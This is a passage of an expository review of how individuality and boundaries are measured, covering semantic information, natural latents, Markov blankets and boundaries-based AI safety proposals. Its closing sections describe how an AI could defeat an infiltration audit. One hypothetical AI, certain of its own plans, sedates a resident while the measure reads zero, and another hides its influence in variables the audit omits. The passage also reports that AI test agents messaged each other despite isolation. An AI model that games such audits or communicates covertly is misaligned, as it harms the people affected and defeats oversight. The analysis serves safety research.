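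A further problem is that the colony's capacity varies with the climate, just as its A* did, from zero when the ground is warm half the time to 1 bit when the temperature never changes. We could report the capacity in the most favourable environment, which is 1 bit, or in the least favourable one, which is zero. Maximising over the system's states gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

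Capacity still depends on the choice of variables. The beetles have a capacity of 1.585 bits if we distinguish three colours and 1 bit if we distinguish two. A finer description never has a lower capacity than a coarser one, so the finest description available always scores highest. For an isolated system in classical physics, that is the microstate. The laws of motion never carry two different microstates to the same one, so every microstate leads to a different future. If we divide the possible microstates into a finite number of small cells of equal volume and treat the motion as a shuffling of those cells, the capacity is the logarithm of their number. A living cat and a dead one then score the same, as they would on any measure that depends only on how atoms move.

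*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) calculates an agent's maximum empowerment only over states from which it can reliably stay safe. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what happens later. Here it measures how much an agent in a small, simulated, ring-shaped world can influence its position two steps ahead. As the world became noisier and repairs more demanding, there were fewer safe states, and empowerment collapsed. Restricting the maximum to safe states avoids giving the agent credit for what it could do only in states it cannot survive. But the result depends on what the researchers count as safe, how many steps ahead they look, and their decision to measure the agent's position.

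### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, also start from survival, but they measure the information a system has about its environment rather than what the system can do. They define semantic information as the part of this information that the system needs to keep existing. To find it, they compare what happens to the system with what would have happened if it had lost that information.

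The calculation starts with the joint probabilities of the system's and the environment's states. Scrambling keeps the probabilities for each but removes any connection between them, as if a researcher had randomly reassigned systems to environments. She then lets both versions run for a time τ and compares the system's viability at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by

V = −H(S_τ)

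where S_τ is the system's state at time τ. A system that is likely to have fallen apart could be in any of a huge number of states, so it has a high entropy and a low viability.

They describe three cases. If we move rocks to different fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. If we move hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean, they will be about as strong an hour later as they would have been otherwise. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to another part of the forest, they cannot find the food, and more of them will die within the year. Only the birds needed their information about the environment.

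Not everything a bird knows about the forest helps it survive, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also partially scramble the information. They define the amount of semantic information as the least information the system can keep without any change in its viability.

They tested this on a simulated agent in a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat if it is within one location of the food, and it dies if it goes too long without eating. When the food is in one of the three middle locations, the agent can eat immediately and doesn't need to know which one. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, which is 1.37 bits. Scrambling everything the agent knew reduced its viability by 22.1 bits.

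Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast this with economic theories in which information is valuable because it helps someone reach a goal, such as making money from trading. In those theories, a scientist assigns the goal from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that a scientist also chooses the viability function, but argue that the function can apply to any physical system and that survival is necessary for almost any other goal.

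The viability function is itself an entropy, so merging states differently could change its value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert correct for this by adding the entropy inside each merged state, weighted by that state's probability. In the beetle example, the entropy with two colours is 0.918 bits. Two-thirds of the beetles are reddish, and each of those is equally likely to be red or orange, which is another 1 bit. The total is 0.918 + (2/3 × 1) = 1.585 bits, the same as with three colours. Two scientists who merge states differently will therefore get the same entropy if they agree on the finest description and on the probabilities within each merged state. For molecules, physics offers a natural candidate for both, but nothing similar is available for larger variables, such as the activities of an ant.

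Even an entropy that everyone agrees on may be a poor measure of survival. A bird frozen solid has a lower thermodynamic entropy than a living one, but it is dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could turn from one into the other without much loss of viability. They consider using the probability that the system is in a state in which it can maintain itself, but someone has to list those states. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate that about one in 2^46,000,000 of the possible arrangements of its atoms is a living bacterium, and nobody knows exactly which ones. They also consider the system's distance from thermal equilibrium, but a system in contact with both a hot body and a cold one may have no equilibrium to measure from.

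In the simulation, the loss of 22.1 bits depends on how much entropy the model assigns to death. The figure of 1.37 bits depends less on the choice of viability function, because we would get the same result if viability were simply the probability that the agent is alive.

Researchers who have since used the framework have chosen different functions for different purposes. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests the work that a system has to do, or how much carbon or phosphorus an organism gains. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses the probability of being in a specified set of states, and notes that the result depends strictly on when one calculates it. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes an application of the framework in which researchers added noise to a forager's senses to find out which information it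 needed to survive.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call three other choices "subjective": where the system ends, how long to wait, and the initial probabilities. If the fully informed observer knows where a particular bird hid its food and what the bird remembers, her initial probabilities contain no correlation to scramble. She therefore finds no semantic information, even though the bird will starve if someone moves the food.

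Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose making the choice of boundary, time and probabilities more objective by looking for those that give the most semantic information, and suggest that this might even detect agents automatically. A* never falls as a system grows, so maximising it can't rule out a system that includes everything. Maximising semantic information can, because such a system has no environment to have information about. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether to maximise the amount of semantic information or its value for survival, and the two could give different boundaries.

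### Variables that different observers can translate

Observers could also accept that they describe the world differently and ask which parts of their descriptions must match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when this is possible, with translation between cultures, between scientific theories and between humans and AI systems in mind. A latent is a variable that an observer uses to explain what she sees, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, use different latents to explain the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell assume that:

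- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into two parts.
- They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts.
- Each observer's latent fully explains the connection between the parts, so that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing about one part from the other.

They then prove that Alice can work out her latent from every latent Bob might use if and only if she can work it out from each part of the observations separately. A latent that meets this condition and explains the connection is a natural latent.

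Suppose all the ants in a nest carry the same scent, every nest has a different scent, and two ants from one nest have nothing else in common. Alice and Bob take two ants from a nest chosen at random. Alice explains their similarity by the scent, which she can smell on either ant. Bob has never thought about scent and explains the similarity by the queen's genes. His explanation has to account for everything the ants share, including the scent, so anyone who knows the queen's genes can work out the scent.

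Alice must be able to find the scent on each ant because Bob might use a complete description of the first ant as his latent. This technically explains the connection between the ants, because once he knows everything about the first ant, looking at it again tells him nothing new about the second. Alice can work out the scent from his latent only if she can find it on the first ant. Bob could equally have described the second ant, so she must be able to find the scent on that ant too.

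The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more. The two sets of tosses will usually have the same majority, heads or tails, unless the coin is almost fair. Given one set, the average uncertainty about the majority in the other is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

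To apply this to individuals, we can treat a system's present state as one part of the observations and its later state as the other. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, one component of a system's state stays the same while everything else gets thoroughly mixed, so the unchanging component is a natural latent. In Hoel's eight-state system, the natural latent is whether the system is in the eighth state, because one step erases which of the other seven states it was in. This gives the same merger that Hoel found by comparing scores, but without giving the states equal weights. For the beetles, the natural latent keeps all three colours separate, since "reddish" doesn't explain why red beetles stay red.

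Many systems have no exact natural latent, because an exact one must be something that anyone can determine with certainty from either state alone. The noisy unit with an A* of 0.87 bits has none. Its present state is an approximate natural latent, but someone who sees only the next state is still uncertain about the present one by 0.13 bits, and the uncertainty grows with every further step. The researcher must again decide how approximate a latent may be, and over how long.

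For the two bits that swap values, the natural latent is the complete state of the pair. An observer who records X and Y can translate it perfectly for one who records X and U, where U is whether the bits match. But neither observer can tell from the translation whether Y or U is the real environment of X.

The theorem also requires observers to agree on their predictions, and the observers of the permanent bit don't. They would still choose the same latent, the bit's value, and disagree only about how much information it carries. Natural latents may therefore help observers agree on what persists even when they can't agree on how much information persists. They help less when an observer has already looked at the bit, because its value is then a constant for her and leaves nothing for a latent to explain.

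Alice and Bob also had to agree to take both ants from the same nest. If they had picked two ants at random from a forest with thousands of nests, the ants would almost never have shared a scent, and there would have been almost nothing to explain. They could have discovered the nests by comparing ants from many places and noting which smelled alike, but only if scent was one of the things they measured.

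## Are Markov blankets boundaries in the world or in a model?

Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into two parts before they look for a natural latent. A Markov blanket uses the same kind of independence to choose the division. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent. Some neuroscientists, philosophers and AI safety researchers use Markov blankets to say where a cell, a mind or a person ends. They disagree about whether this boundary exists in the organism itself or only in a model of it.

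### How a blanket screens off the outside

In symbols, a blanket satisfies

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

Suppose the sun shines on an ants' nest half the time. The nest is warm nine times in ten when the sun shines and cool nine times in ten when it doesn't, and the colony's activity follows the nest's warmth just as reliably. Activity then matches the sunshine 82 percent of the time, so each carries 0.32 bits of information about the other. But the nest's temperature is a Markov blanket between the two, because someone who already knows whether the nest is warm learns nothing more about the colony's activity from the sunshine.

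We can add more variables, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another:

sunshine → nest temperature → activity → food store ← raids

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988. As the philosopher Andy Clark (2017) explains in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For the colony's activity, these are respectively the nest temperature, the food store and raids by a rival colony.

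The blanket includes the raids because, although they do not affect the colony's activity, they carry information about it once we have looked at the store. Suppose the colony is equally likely to be active or quiet, rivals raid half the time, and the store is full only if the colony was active and nobody raided it. If we find the store empty, the probability that the colony was active is 1/3. Learning that there was a raid raises it to 1/2, and learning that there was none lowers it to zero.

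Every variable and every group of variables in the graph has a blanket. The blanket of the nest temperature is the sunshine and the activity. If we treat the activity and the food store together as the inside, their blanket is the nest temperature and the raids. The blankets also change with the variables we model, even though the ants stay the same. If we add the ants' body temperature as a step between the nest temperature and the activity, it replaces the nest temperature in the activity's blanket. If we leave out both temperatures, the sunshine takes their place.

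Whether a set of variables is a Markov blanket also depends on what the observer knows. Abram Demski (2023) notes in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that any set of variables is a blanket for an observer who knows the value of every variable, because no further information can change her beliefs. The same observer found no individuals when using A*.

### From a statistical tool to the edge of a living thing

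Statisticians use Markov blankets to save work. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) draw a network of 20 variables in which the blanket of one variable contains six others, so anyone who knows those six can ignore the remaining 13 when estimating it. They call this a "Pearl blanket" and regard it as a feature of the graph. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. It is named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle is the rival theory of individuality that Maxwell Ramstead works on. Roughly, the principle describes a living thing as a system that stays in states that are unsurprising for a thing of its kind, as a fish stays in water.

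Bruineberg and colleagues trace the second kind of blanket to a simulation Friston published in 2013. In it, particles moved through a thick fluid and affected one another at short range. Friston drew a graph of which particles electrochemically affected which others, took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. When he coloured the particles by group, the blanket surrounded the inside like a cell membrane.

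Bruineberg and colleagues find the membrane unsurprising, since the blanket of particles that interact only at short range will consist mostly of their neighbours. They also point out that Friston chose the size of the inside, and that he left the simulation's Newtonian forces out of his graph without explaining why. Their main complaint is that he found the blanket in the graph and then attributed it to the fluid. They think much of the later literature does the same. In one paper they quote, a Markov blanket can describe an organism's boundary, but a page later the organism's existence depends on conserving its blanket.

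Friston and Pearl mean different things by a Markov blanket, as the example of a candle flame shows. Clark quotes Friston's remark that the surface of a cell may be a Markov blanket but that a flame cannot have one, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. By Pearl's definition, however, every variable in a graph of a flame has a blanket. Friston must therefore require something that Pearl's mathematics cannot provide, such as a pattern that lasts.

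Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show how a Markov blanket can misplace a system's boundary without further assumptions. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make neurons in the patient's spine fire. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the firing of the spinal neurons is its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so Pearl's rule makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary. If we instead count the spinal neurons as inside and the movement of the leg as the effect, another person could also move the leg by kicking it, so the kick would be part of the boundary. Looking for the last cause before the inside begins doesn't settle the matter either, because a finer model will always contain a closer one. For example, a tendon, a muscle and a nerve lie between the hammer and the spinal neurons.

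According to Bruineberg and colleagues, researchers can treat blankets as tools for reasoning with a model, which is harmless but doesn't tell them where an organism ends. If they instead claim that organisms literally have blankets and perform inference within them, they need additional premises, and their philosophical argument depends on those premises.

### Does an agent need a single boundary?

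Philosophers who use Markov blankets to locate the mind disagree about where its boundary lies. Jakob Hohwy puts it where the senses deliver their input and where the brain's predictions about movement end, mainly in the spinal cord. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) offer blankets as precise criteria for the mind's boundaries and conclude that these are nested, and that some include objects in the environment. Clark agrees with Hohwy that there are boundaries, but he thinks biological agents have many and that these can move. He also thinks a theorist's interests determine which to stress.

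Bruineberg and colleagues could cite this disagreement as evidence that the mathematics doesn't decide the question. But according to one of the 35 commentaries published with their article, we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary. On this view, adding assumptions to pick one out isn't arbitrary, and needing them is no reason to suspect that boundaries are merely useful fictions. Another commentator holds that the type of blanket matters less than the model that determines it. The blanket can be a physical surface in some models, and the commentator considers what such a model would need.

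These replies are right that many boundaries can all be real, as when a cell with a membrane sits inside an animal with a skin. Once two biologists agree on the variables and their probabilities, they can also test whether the membrane screens off the cell's interior, and their opinions won't affect the result. But by the same test, the nest temperature and the raids are the blanket of an ant colony's activity and food store, and few biologists would call them the edge of anything. The test finds candidates, but a biologist still needs a reason to call one of them the boundary of an agent. That reason may be a good one. A physiologist studying the reflex can count the spinal neurons as part of the patient, while a court asking what the patient intended may not. This is consistent with the replies, but accepting it means accepting the main point of Bruineberg and colleagues, that identifying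 an agent's boundary depends on assumptions beyond the test.

### The free-energy principle as maximum entropy

In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) respond to critics who accuse users of the free-energy principle of mistaking a model for reality. They argue that the principle is the counterpart of Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, and that the accusation is itself a fallacy.

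Let s be the state of a thing, including its blanket, and e the state of the environment. The inside and the environment both vary with the blanket, so under the assumptions of the theory a scientist can match the thing's average internal state to the environment's average state. She can then read the internal state as an estimate of what is outside. Call the probabilities in this estimate q(e). The free energy is

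F = Σ q(e) log[q(e)/p(e|s)] − log p(s)

The first term is the relative entropy between the estimate and the true probabilities given the thing's state, and it is never negative. The second is the surprise of that state, which is high for states that are rare for such a thing. Suppose an ant's state has a probability of 1/2, so its surprise is 1 bit, and the ground is warm with a probability of 0.9 given that state. If the ant's internal state corresponds to even odds on warm ground, the relative entropy is 0.74 bits and F is 1.74 bits. If it corresponds to a probability of 0.9, the relative entropy is 0 and F is 1 bit, its minimum for that state.

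To see the connection with Jaynes, we can reverse the sign and write J(e) for −log p(e|s):

−F = −Σ q(e) log q(e) − Σ q(e) J(e) + log p(s)

The last term does not depend on q, so minimising free energy means maximising the entropy of q minus the average of J under q. The calculation is the same as for the die, with J(e) in place of the number of spots and a multiplier of −1. The solution is proportional to exp(−J(e)), which is p(e|s).

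But the constraint in Jaynes's problem contained less information than the constraint here. Jaynes started with one average and derived six probabilities from it. J is the logarithm of the distribution being derived, so writing down J already specifies that distribution. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model "does most of the heavy lifting" and that researchers still have to find the right constraints.

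Ramstead and colleagues then ask what a scientist should expect of the thing, rather than what the thing should expect of its environment. The scientist maximises the entropy of the thing's internal states, under the constraint that their average squared distance from the best estimate of the environment stays within a certain limit. The result is a bell curve centred on that estimate. They regard the two calculations as dual, since one models the environment from the thing's point of view and the other models the thing from outside. Both maximise entropy under constraints, so Ramstead and colleagues call the resulting models "Jaynes optimal", meaning that the models use all the known constraints and assume nothing more.

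### Whose model is it?

The defence depends on separating two models. The scientist's model, p, gives the joint probabilities of the thing, its blanket and its environment. The thing's own model, q, is the one the scientist attributes to its internal states. Ramstead and colleagues describe the scientist's model as a map of a part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map. They add that the thing need not literally perform inference, just as a thrown ball need not calculate its path. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence.

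This answers the charge that the theory must confuse the two models. It also makes clear that the blanket is, at least in practice, the scientist's, because it is a pattern of independence in p, and p is the scientist's. Ramstead and colleagues accept that what modellers call a system reflects what they can observe and identify as lasting. They also think nobody can falsify the free-energy principle directly, any more than calculus, so a researcher who puts the blanket in the wrong place has a wrong model but hasn't refuted the principle.

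Still, Ramstead and colleagues make two stronger claims. The first is that a thing can exist only if it is separate from everything else. That may be true, but a biologist can't use it to decide which of the many separations in her model belongs to the thing. The second is that things which model their environments can be expected to use maximum entropy themselves, because it is the best method. Jaynes's arguments concern how an observer ought to reason, and it doesn't follow that a cell reasons that way. Ramstead and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the thing is an optimal estimator, and they count anything that tracks its surroundings as an estimator. That standard is so broad that it also attributes beliefs about the bath to a thermometer. Their case for calling the method optimal also cites Shore and Johnson, and Uffink disputed proofs of that kind.

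The appeal to Jaynes therefore supports a modest reading, on which a Markov blanket is a boundary in a model. A maximum-entropy model is the best a scientist can do with her information and variables, and another scientist with different variables may correctly find a different blanket.

### Leaks in and out

AI safety researchers have a different use for blankets. They want to describe what a powerful AI system should leave alone. The researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system as a part of the world with four kinds of state around and within it:

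- V, the viscera, is the interior.
- A, the active boundary, contains the features that the interior mainly controls, such as movements.
- P, the passive boundary, contains the features that the environment mainly controls, such as what the eyes register.
- E is the environment.

The condition I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0 is symmetric, so it would still hold if we swapped the inside and the outside. Ramstead and colleagues embrace this and treat the environment as an agent that models the organism. Critch wants to tell action from perception, so he calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. He measures the leaks in each direction separately. With a prime for the next state, as before, the leaks at each step are

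infiltration = I(V',A'; E | V,A,P)

exfiltration = I(P',E'; V | A,P,E)

and he combines the steps by taking, for example, their average or their maximum. Infiltration is what the environment tells us about the system's next interior and next action, beyond what the system's own state already does. Exfiltration is what the interior tells us about the outside without first passing through an action.

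Infiltration looks much like environmental determination, nC = I(S';E|S). If the system S consists of V, A and P, then

nC = infiltration + I(P';E | V,A,P,V',A')

The extra term is roughly what the environment contributes to the system's next perceptions. Critch leaves it out because perceptions are supposed to depend on the environment.

Krakauer and colleagues' measure, nC, cannot distinguish an animal that only sees the weather from one whose interior the weather sometimes also sets directly. Suppose the weather is a fair coin toss at every step. An animal's eyes copy the weather, its interior copies what its eyes last registered, and its action copies its interior. Then nC is 1 bit, because the weather determines what the eyes register next, but infiltration is zero. Now suppose that one time in ten the weather sets the interior directly, as a sudden frost might. nC is still 1 bit, but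 infiltration rises to 0.05 bits.

Critch also requires the boundary and interior to carry out a decision-making process that maintains all of these properties. He describes the process by a rule that predicts the next V and A from the present V, A and P, ignoring the environment. If we measure the rule's error by average relative entropy, the error of the best possible rule at each step equals the infiltration. So if infiltration is above zero, we cannot fully describe the system's behaviour as its own decisions.

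Critch's requirement that a boundary maintain itself gives a reason to prefer some Markov blankets to others, which Pearl's rule does not. For example, the temperature and raids around an ant colony's food store do nothing to preserve themselves as a boundary. The requirement also separates Critch's theory from Friston's. Critch thinks that organisms exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise, and that many of them settle for good enough instead of minimising anything. His definition still depends on choices, and he does not claim otherwise. Someone has to factor the world into V, A, P and E, and the formulas take a probability distribution over histories as an input, just as A* takes a reference distribution.

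### Violations as leaks into a person

Chris Lakin proposed turning the definition into a rule for AI systems. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), he defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. A virus that gets into your cells is a violation, but light that enters your eyes is not, because it reaches your brain through your senses and you can decide how to respond. Reading someone's mind is exfiltration, because the information gets out without the person choosing to express it.

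Lakin accepts that no real blanket is perfect, since viruses get in and brain activity spreads into the surrounding fields. But he argues that people actively try to reduce such leaks, much as a bacterium lets things in through its channels and resists anything that pierces its membrane. He hypothesizes that most, if not all, active harm from AI would forcefully violate this separation. For example, murder would violate a physical boundary, and mind control would violate an informational one.

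Crossing a boundary can be harmless. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary because each opens by its own decision rule. Harm can also occur without what the formula counts as a crossing. A lie that its victim hears counts as perception, so it adds nothing to infiltration, however much damage it does. A commenter on Lakin's post similarly objected that knowing an attacker can take you over only through your normal inputs doesn't help much.

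An AI system would also have to find the blankets. Lakin suggests causal discovery, or using data to work out which variables affect which others. When another commenter called the line between an agent and its environment subjective, Lakin replied that he did not think it was, at least not straightforwardly. How to define the line is a separate question from whether the proposal can work if the line depends on the observer.

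### The grasshopper

Demski thought such proposals were doomed, for a reason he credits to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which Lakin wrote up as an imaginary conversation, illustrates it with a grasshopper. Suppose each variable in a model describes a small region of space at one moment, and the grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, and the model has to cover both possibilities. If we put both landing places inside the blanket, we include some empty air, but if we leave both out, we lose the grasshopper when it jumps. Krakauer and colleagues face the same problem with Doubrovinski's bacterium, which swims out of the measured patch of water.

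Demski pointed out that if we instead included a variable in the model that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes, we would already have specified where the agent is, and would no longer need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind natural latents, replied that this idea of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be a set of variables in the original graph or any quantity we can calculate from them, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin happens to be. Demski came to agree, marked his post as no longer endorsed, and explained that he had needlessly assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. Lakin then removed the objection from his own post.

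The reply shows that a blanket can follow a moving agent, but not how to find that blanket. To calculate the skin's temperature from a record of every region, we need a way to tell which regions contain skin. Wentworth himself granted that the simplest version of the theory lacks something about where the agent is. Demski also noted that if blankets no longer come from a causal graph, they may lose the causal directions that Critch needs to separate perception from action.

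A commenter on Lakin's post, drawing on the free-energy principle, similarly suggested that the best model of a grasshopper describes the animal and its properties, such as hunger, temperature and distance from the light, rather than regions of space. In that model, a jump changes the properties but not the boundary. Lakin asked how an AI system would find these properties in the first place.

### Searching unlabelled data for agents

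Gunnar Zarncke (2025) tried to write a program that does such a search. His post *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* starts from the worry that a powerful agent might not look like one. If researchers label a variable "player 1's position", they have already decided that there is a player 1. So he wanted to find agents in unlabeled numbers recorded over time.

The program works in five steps:

1. It discards variables that hardly change.
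2. It sorts the rest into a number of clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. It tests each cluster for a blanket, allowing a small leak, ε.
4. If the test fails, it reduces the number of clusters and tries again.
5. It classifies the variables as inputs, outputs or internal states of a cluster, or as external to it.

The exact condition, with no leak, is that the cluster's next internal state is independent of the next external state, given the cluster's present inputs, outputs and internal state.

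Zarncke tested the program on a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment. The program received all the observable variables that the simulation produced, but no labels showing which belonged to which controller. It still relied on a prior choice of variables, because each one described the state of a controller or of the environment, and none described a patch of space that a controller might leave. For agents that move, Zarncke suggests looking for quantities that stay the same as the agent changes position, but the program does not include this search.

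Even with helpful variables, the program drew some unexpected boundaries. It quickly merged controllers that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also treated several solar panels in different places as one agent, because they all responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but later decided it made sense. A variable that rarely changed was likely to be misclassified without a great deal of data, so he redesigned the controllers to avoid rare changes. The first step would discard the bit that never changes.

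Zarncke says the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data. It needs many observations, the agents must not change much while these are collected, and the number of combinations to check grows rapidly with the number of variables. He notes that intervening, as people do when they prod something to see whether it moves away, would reveal more about causes, but he left that for later work. The method can also put the boundary in the wrong place or miss an agent if the data omit something that affects several of the agent's parts. This could happen with a program built on a language model, which may run on several computers and rely on human operators.

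## Does dependence on the observer undermine such boundaries as a safety concept?

Boundaries could help make AI safe in three ways. An AI could follow a rule against crossing the boundary around a person. Auditors could use boundaries to find agents inside a larger system, as Zarncke tried to do. And a society could decide what deserves protection by measuring which things are individuals. The rule needs one boundary that everyone applies, while auditors can work with several provisional ones. A standard for protection also has to be fair to the people it covers.

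### What davidad wanted from boundaries

The most prominent proposal for a rule comes from David Dalrymple (known online as davidad). In his Open Agency Architecture, published in 2022, people confine a very capable AI and accept from it only plans that provably meet a set of safety conditions. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes the plan's underlying hypothesis that people can list some understandable features of the future such that, if all of them stay near zero, humanity very probably survives. Dalrymple hoped that boundary violations would make up most of this list. In January 2023, his favourite goal for a powerful AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered far less ambitious than teaching it human values.

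Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) compares this to a minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that works. The AI would try to minimise "~objective" violations of its citizens' boundaries, where the tilde means "roughly". Dalrymple endorsed the description, but Lakin disagreed with giving an AI that task.

In a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple said that his ultimate goal was to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agreed that protecting boundaries would provide much, but not all, of what "safety" should mean. People would have to specify things like clean air and water separately. According to an explanation of his plan that Lakin quotes, the AI could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not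 from cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's Markov blanket. Dalrymple also called the existing mathematics' assumption of a single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate".

The British research agency ARIA funded Dalrymple's wider plan through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, so the programme would concentrate on tools for mathematical proof. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, the programme's director, sets out its current aims, which include secure software and reliable power grids. She does not mention personal boundaries, but one of her examples is relevant to them. A specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

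### An AI that is certain of its own plans

Critch measures leakage into a person, which he calls infiltration, as I(V',A'; E | V,A,P), where V is the person's interior, A her actions, P her perceptions and E the environment. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* allows "any given distribution" in this formula, so an AI that had to obey a limit on infiltration might use its own beliefs as that distribution.

Suppose an AI runs an apartment building. One resident goes out every evening unless the AI releases an odourless sedative through the vents, in which case she stays in. The gas acts on her brain without passing through her senses, so it is a clear case of infiltration. If the AI considers itself equally likely to release the gas or not, infiltration is 1 bit, because the gas completely determines what she does. If the AI is 99 percent sure that it will release the gas, infiltration is 0.08 bits. If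 it has decided to sedate her every evening, infiltration is zero, the same as for an AI that never releases the gas.

Infiltration cannot exceed the uncertainty about the environment, H(E|V,A,P), or the uncertainty about what the person will think and do next, H(V',A'|V,A,P). An AI that has no uncertainty about one of these will therefore measure no leakage into her, however much it influences her. In the sedative case, the AI has to be certain that the gas will be there or that she will stay in, and knowing how people react to the sedative isn't enough. Leakage out of a person has the same problem. Once an AI has learned everything in her mind, it measures zero exfiltration when it reads her mind again.

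The sedative example is inferred from Critch's formula, but Lakin published a brief version of the argument in his dialogue with Dalrymple. He suggested that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you could scan someone's brain in detail and simulate it, he wrote, "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". Dalrymple had just suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game. He wanted this to work even for an AI that could model people so well that it would otherwise treat them like computer-controlled characters in a video game, but he added that he had not thought much about the idea.

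Having someone else calculate the leakage does not help enough. An auditor who watches the building for a year will record gas every evening and a resident who never goes out. If she uses those frequencies, she will also get zero, as with the A* of the bit that never changes. She has to consider what would happen on an evening without gas.

An interventional measure does this. If the auditor's calculation sets the gas at random with even odds, the result is 1 bit, whatever the AI believes or plans. She could also report that the gas changes the probability of the resident going out from 1 to 0. So the argument defeats a rule based on the AI's own beliefs, and any rule based only on people's observations, but not a rule about the effects of interventions.

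Sedating residents at random to measure infiltration would itself violate their boundaries, a practical problem that does not arise with ants or electrons. The auditor therefore needs a model of how people respond to gas. That model may be wrong, but medical evidence can correct a mistake about sedatives. The AI's calculation of zero was not this kind of mistake, since all its predictions were accurate.

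### Influence that an audit does not measure

The second law, as Jaynes restated it, covers only the variables an experimenter has chosen, which is how the trickster with two kinds of argon could seem to break it. Jaynes was writing about gases, but we can infer from his work that an audit of an AI has the same weakness. The weakness matters more for AI because an AI, unlike a gas, can search for variables that the observer has overlooked. If developers reward an AI for results and penalise it for measured leakage, the plans that score best may be those that influence people in ways nobody is measuring, even if the AI has no aim of deceiving anyone.

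Suppose the AI in the apartment building has two gases. Either one alone keeps the resident in, but they cancel each other out, so she goes out if the air contains both or neither. The AI releases each gas on a random half of the evenings. An auditor who knows about only the first gas will find that the resident stays in half the time, whether or not that gas is present. The auditor will therefore calculate an infiltration of zero, although the two gases together completely determine whether the resident goes out. She would still calculate zero if she set the first gas at random herself, as long as the AI kept releasing the second as before.

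If the auditor has described the person completely, leaving out part of the environment can only lower the measured infiltration. A positive result is then good evidence of a leak, but a result of zero shows only that the measured variables carry no information about the person by themselves. Leaving out part of the person can raise the measured infiltration. For example, if the auditor does not record what the resident hears, an ordinary remark that changes the resident's mind may look like a direct intrusion, because the speaker's memory of making the remark still helps predict what the resident does.

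Critch's definition avoids this problem in principle, since V, A, P and E together are supposed to describe the whole world without simplification. But nobody can record everything, so any real audit would still have the problem.

One reply is that engineers rely on entropy even though it depends on their choice of variables. Jaynes saw the freedom to choose variables as an advantage. This reply is a good answer to the claim that a quantity must be useless if it depends on a choice. It doesn't answer the argument about omitted variables, because steam does not change its behaviour to exploit the variables an engineer leaves out.

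Computer security is a closer comparison than steam engineering, because security engineers expect opponents to search for their oversights. Lakin's compilation includes the work of Mark Miller, a computer scientist who tries to ensure that each process in a computer can read or change only what it should. For an AI, this would mean limiting the channels of influence instead of measuring the influence afterwards. This helps most inside software, where designers create the channels themselves, but they can still miss one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that test agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reported this communication. An auditor who checked only the approved channels could have mistaken such a group for separate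 individuals.

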